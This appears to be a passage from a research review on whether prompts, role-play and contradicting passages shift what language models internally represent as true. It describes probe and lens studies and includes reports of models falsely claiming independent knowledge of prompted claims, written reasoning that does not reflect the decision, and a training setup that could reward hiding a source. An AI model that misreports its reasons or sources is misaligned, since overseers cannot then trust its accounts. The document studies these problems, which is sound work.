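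Lampinen and colleagues replayed two ready-made conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic. The accuracy of Gemma's answers also fell after the chakras conversation, from 99 to 95 percent on general facts and from 78 percent to zero on questions about chakras.

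A conversation about consciousness that Gemma itself produced had a similar effect. The margin barely changed after the model produced a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious, but still much less than after the conversations.

### Playing a role or changing what counts as true

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and its knowledge had not fundamentally changed. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that they are conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with a final exchange in which the user reveals that this was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved much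 of the way back, but not far enough to favour the right answers.

Another reading is that the conversation changed what the model treated as true for as long as it stayed in the prompt. The results for general facts held steady, so the conversation had not simply scrambled the probe or made the model favour falsehoods in general. The probe had also kept working when the model was explicitly told to answer falsely. But the swings during the argument are hard to reconcile with this reading, because a belief is a stable disposition and shouldn't reverse whenever the speaker changes.

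The direction may also have stopped meaning "factual" for some questions. Training on opposite day removes one confusion between truth and the expected answer, but a long conversation may create others. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues altered Gemma's activations just before it answered. A change that pushed it towards "yes" in an empty prompt pushed it towards "no" on the chakras questions after the chakras conversation. If a direction can have opposite effects in two contexts, a score along it may not mean the same thing in both.

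Studies of short role-play prompts support the first reading. Von Klinski and colleagues gave three models system prompts such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" and placed both a true and a false reply after each prompt. They used a new probe whose training examples, like those of Lampinen and colleagues, included instructions to answer falsely. The probe ranked true replies above false ones in about 98 percent of comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B, and in more than 90 percent on the other two models, including Gemma 3 27B. So Gemma's activations still distinguished true replies from false ones when the prompt called for falsehoods. However, the test covered only single replies, and a model may adopt a role more fully over a long conversation.

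In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. With a detailed system prompt, the model took on the character's identity in every test. The probe scored false claims that the character would have accepted, such as light travelling through an invisible aether, as slightly closer to true than other false claims on the same topics, but it did not rate them as true.

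Slocum and colleagues got a different result from the same model. With their persuasive prompts, standard probes classified most of the less outlandish false claims as true. These prompts argued for particular claims, while Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character. Arguing for a claim may therefore change a model's internal representations more than assigning the model a role does, which would support the view that explanations revise beliefs. But the two groups used different claims and probes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

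### Passages that contradict what a model knows

A conversation about chakras is a long way from a paragraph about a village. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, came closer by using passages that Xie and colleagues had generated to agree or disagree with a model's knowledge. They told four models with 3 to 12 billion weights to write text supporting or refuting a statement, and subtracted the activations for the false version from those for the true one. The result is a "truth vector" for that statement. They then measured the angle θ between the vector without a passage, v₀, and the vector with one, v₁:

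θ = arccos[(v₀ · v₁) / (|v₀| |v₁|)].

Contradicting passages turned the vector further than agreeing ones. In three of the models, the angle for contradicting passages grew again in the later layers, which may mean that the conflict was still unresolved there. But the angle doesn't show which answer the model ended up treating as true. The contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words against 51, so length is a possible cause here, as in the central experiment.

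Older work offers some evidence that models use these directions when they reason. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a conclusion, such as "The children are wet". The premise generally affected the probe's score for the conclusion. When they shifted the model's representation of the premise along the probe's direction, the conclusion's score tended to change with it. Herrmann and Levinstein require this kind of link when they say that a model must *use* its marks of truth.

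Irrelevant premises often changed the score too. If the Kodimunai passage raised the score for "few households own a boat", researchers would need to check that a passage about another village didn't also raise it.

### Reading words for "false" in the activations

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put a single false claim into the system prompt, such as that light travels slower than sound in air, inside a tag that labelled it as a fact. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, either in its reasoning or in its answer.

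An ordinary Qwen3-8B met this standard on about 9 percent of simple questions. It went along with the claims more often, but usually cited the prompt as their source. In a smaller test on 80 claims, it acted on the claim in 30 percent of responses, and did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent. The usual scoring method for these experiments would count all of the 30 percent as changed answers.

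To look inside the model, they used the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A probe answers one question chosen in advance, whereas the lens produces a ranked list of words that the model's current activity is disposed to make it say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, it estimates how a small change in the activations h at position t would alter the final layer's activations at the same or a later position t′, and averages this over many texts:

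J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ approximates their effect on the final layer, and the model's output step converts the result into word scores. The averaging is meant to capture what those activations generally lead a model to say, even if the model doesn't say it in a particular case.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten top-ranked words expressed falsity, using a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms such as "wrong" and "mistaken". The count averaged 0.534 across the middle layers just after the ordinary model had processed a false claim in the tag, and 0.007 after a true one. The model's activations therefore represented many of the claims as false, even though the tag labelled them as facts.

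Both results changed in a version of the model trained on thousands of other false claims, each placed in the tag. On claims it had never seen, its belief rate rose to 86 percent, and its falsity count for false claims fell to 0.013, almost the same as the 0.010 for true ones. The 86 percent may include responses that named the prompt. For a version trained on 100 claims, the main text gives a belief rate of 65 percent, but an appendix gives about 54 percent for belief without citing the prompt.

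The low count may mean that the trained model came to treat tagged claims as true, as Sutradhar and Roger are inclined to think. But the training also reduced the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model had apparently become less ready to flag false statements in a system prompt in general. The lens also misses concepts that don't fit into a single vocabulary item, and a model could represent a claim as false without being disposed to say "wrong".

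The models' responses to rebuttals give the lens some support. After two rebuttals, the ordinary model still asserted the false claim in 0.6 percent of conversations, while the trained models, which had much lower counts, did so in about half. Within a single trained model, the link between lower counts and continued assertion was less dependable. It was absent in the version described above and moderate in a version with further training, which kept asserting claims with higher counts less often.

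Sutradhar and Roger's main warning is about that further training. It rewarded the model for acting on a false claim without mentioning the prompt, which is almost exactly how they measured belief. A model could earn the reward by learning not to mention its source, without believing the claim any more than before. They say this makes their behavioural results harder to trust. The lens was not part of the reward, so it provides a more independent check, but not a conclusive one.

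### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lampinen and colleagues found that a prompt could reverse a model's internal readings without any training, whereas Sutradhar and Roger found that an untrained model kept flagging a prompted claim as false. The studies differ in many ways, so both results could easily be right.

| What the prompt contained | Model | Readout | Result without further training |
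|---|---|---|---|
| One false sentence labelled as a fact (Sutradhar and Roger) | Qwen3-8B | Words for falsity | Falsity still registered |
| A persona that rejects the facts (von Klinski and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models | Probe trained on instructions to answer falsely | True replies still scored higher |
| A long conversation in which the model takes a position (Lampinen and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B | Probe with the opposite-day control | Readings reversed on the topic |
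| A persuasive case for a false claim (Slocum and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | Standard probe | Readings reversed for most claims, except the egregious ones |

The most obvious difference is in the prompts. A bare sentence gives a model nothing to connect with what it knows, while a conversation supplies many turns of supporting text, much of it written as the model's own replies. Length alone probably isn't enough, since long stories had little effect on Gemma. In Sutradhar and Roger's study, rewriting a tagged claim as a news article or policy document made the trained Qwen model more likely to cite its source, and the rate at which it believed the claim without citing the source fell from 77 to about 40 percent.

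The readouts also measure different things. A probe compares the scores of two answers, so the wrong answer can score higher even if the model would still call it false. The lens could miss a shift that changed which answer scored higher but produced no words for falsity. Model size may also matter, because Lampinen and colleagues saw weaker reversals in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and almost none in a 4-billion-parameter one.

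The Kodimunai rationale falls between these cases. It is longer than a bare claim and gives reasons, but the model hasn't defended it. To test its effect, researchers could separately give one model the plain sentence, the repeated sentence, the rationale, and a conversation in which the model had already defended the rationale, and take both readings each time. If the rationale changed the readings and repetition didn't, that would be the first internal evidence that the explanation had an effect beyond that of extra words.

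### What models write about their own decisions

A simpler approach is to read the model's explanation of its answer. Many current models reason in writing before they reply, so we might expect a model that changed its mind because of the rationale to say so. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether such reasoning reflects the decision it accompanies.

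He took 200 questions from PopQA, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones, and paired each with a document giving a wrong answer. He tested eight models, counting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice each, once with extended reasoning and once without. Each model wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered. In one condition, the document came after the model's own earlier answer. In another, he told the model to use its own knowledge and warned it that the document might contain errors.

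Models sometimes followed the document in one of these conditions and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata compared the two pieces of reasoning in each such pair, after removing phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". Reasoning for opposite answers had an average similarity score of 0.784, only slightly below the 0.817 for reasoning that led to the same answer. Unrelated pieces of reasoning averaged 0.140.

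One question asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, and the document called him a politician. In both of its replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that Seki had co-discovered a famous comet and taught the guitar. In one, it said a politician might share his name and followed the document. In the other, it said the claim didn't match what it knew and rejected it. Most of the text in both replies consisted of recalled facts that would have fit either answer.

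The comparison somewhat overstates how little the reasoning changed. The phrases that Jeripity Venkata removed are often where a model says which source it trusts and why. Such similarity scores also depend mostly on subject matter, so a "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning may barely change them. Even if the reasoning did stay nearly the same, it could still affect the answer. Two jurors could summarise the same evidence in nearly the same words and vote differently, and this wouldn't show that their votes had nothing to do with the evidence.

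Only 71 pairs had opposite answers, and no model supplied more than 13 of them. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly differed between opposite answers. It tended to cite specific facts when it saw the document after its own answer, and to say it lacked specific knowledge when told to rely on what it knew. For the models that exposed their internal reasoning, that reasoning varied more with the decision than the text shown to the user did, but Gemini accounted for nearly all of this difference.

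Stated confidence was slightly more informative. On obscure subjects, models reported higher confidence when they had known the answer beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation. Models also tended to report lower confidence when they followed the document. Jeripity Venkata recommends monitoring confidence rather than arguments, but a correlation this weak is of little use for judging any single answer. The models also rated their confidence after writing their reasoning, so they may have chosen ratings to fit it.

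When told to answer only from the document, the models gave its wrong answer 97.8 percent of the time on average and never gave the correct one. As on the context task, a model can give such answers without changing its beliefs, and a fluent justification adds little evidence that its beliefs have changed.

A model may also claim to know something it has only just read. After a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that there was indeed a village of that name in Nebraska. An automatic check flagged claims of independent knowledge in 15 percent of the answers in which Llama followed the document, though about 40 percent of the check's flags were false alarms. This is a problem for Sutradhar and Roger's measure, which treats a failure to cite the prompt as a sign of belief and so would count a model as believing a claim even if the model had invented its own support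 for it.

A model's account of why it changed its answer is weak evidence that it revised a belief. After reading the Kodimunai rationale, a model might write that better schools and nearby cities have drawn people away from fishing. But those reasons are already in the prompt, so a model that switched because the passage repeatedly stated its answer could also copy them. The account would be more credible if the model went back to "fishing" when researchers deleted the sentence about schools and cities, but stayed with the professions when they deleted an equally long sentence that gave no reason.
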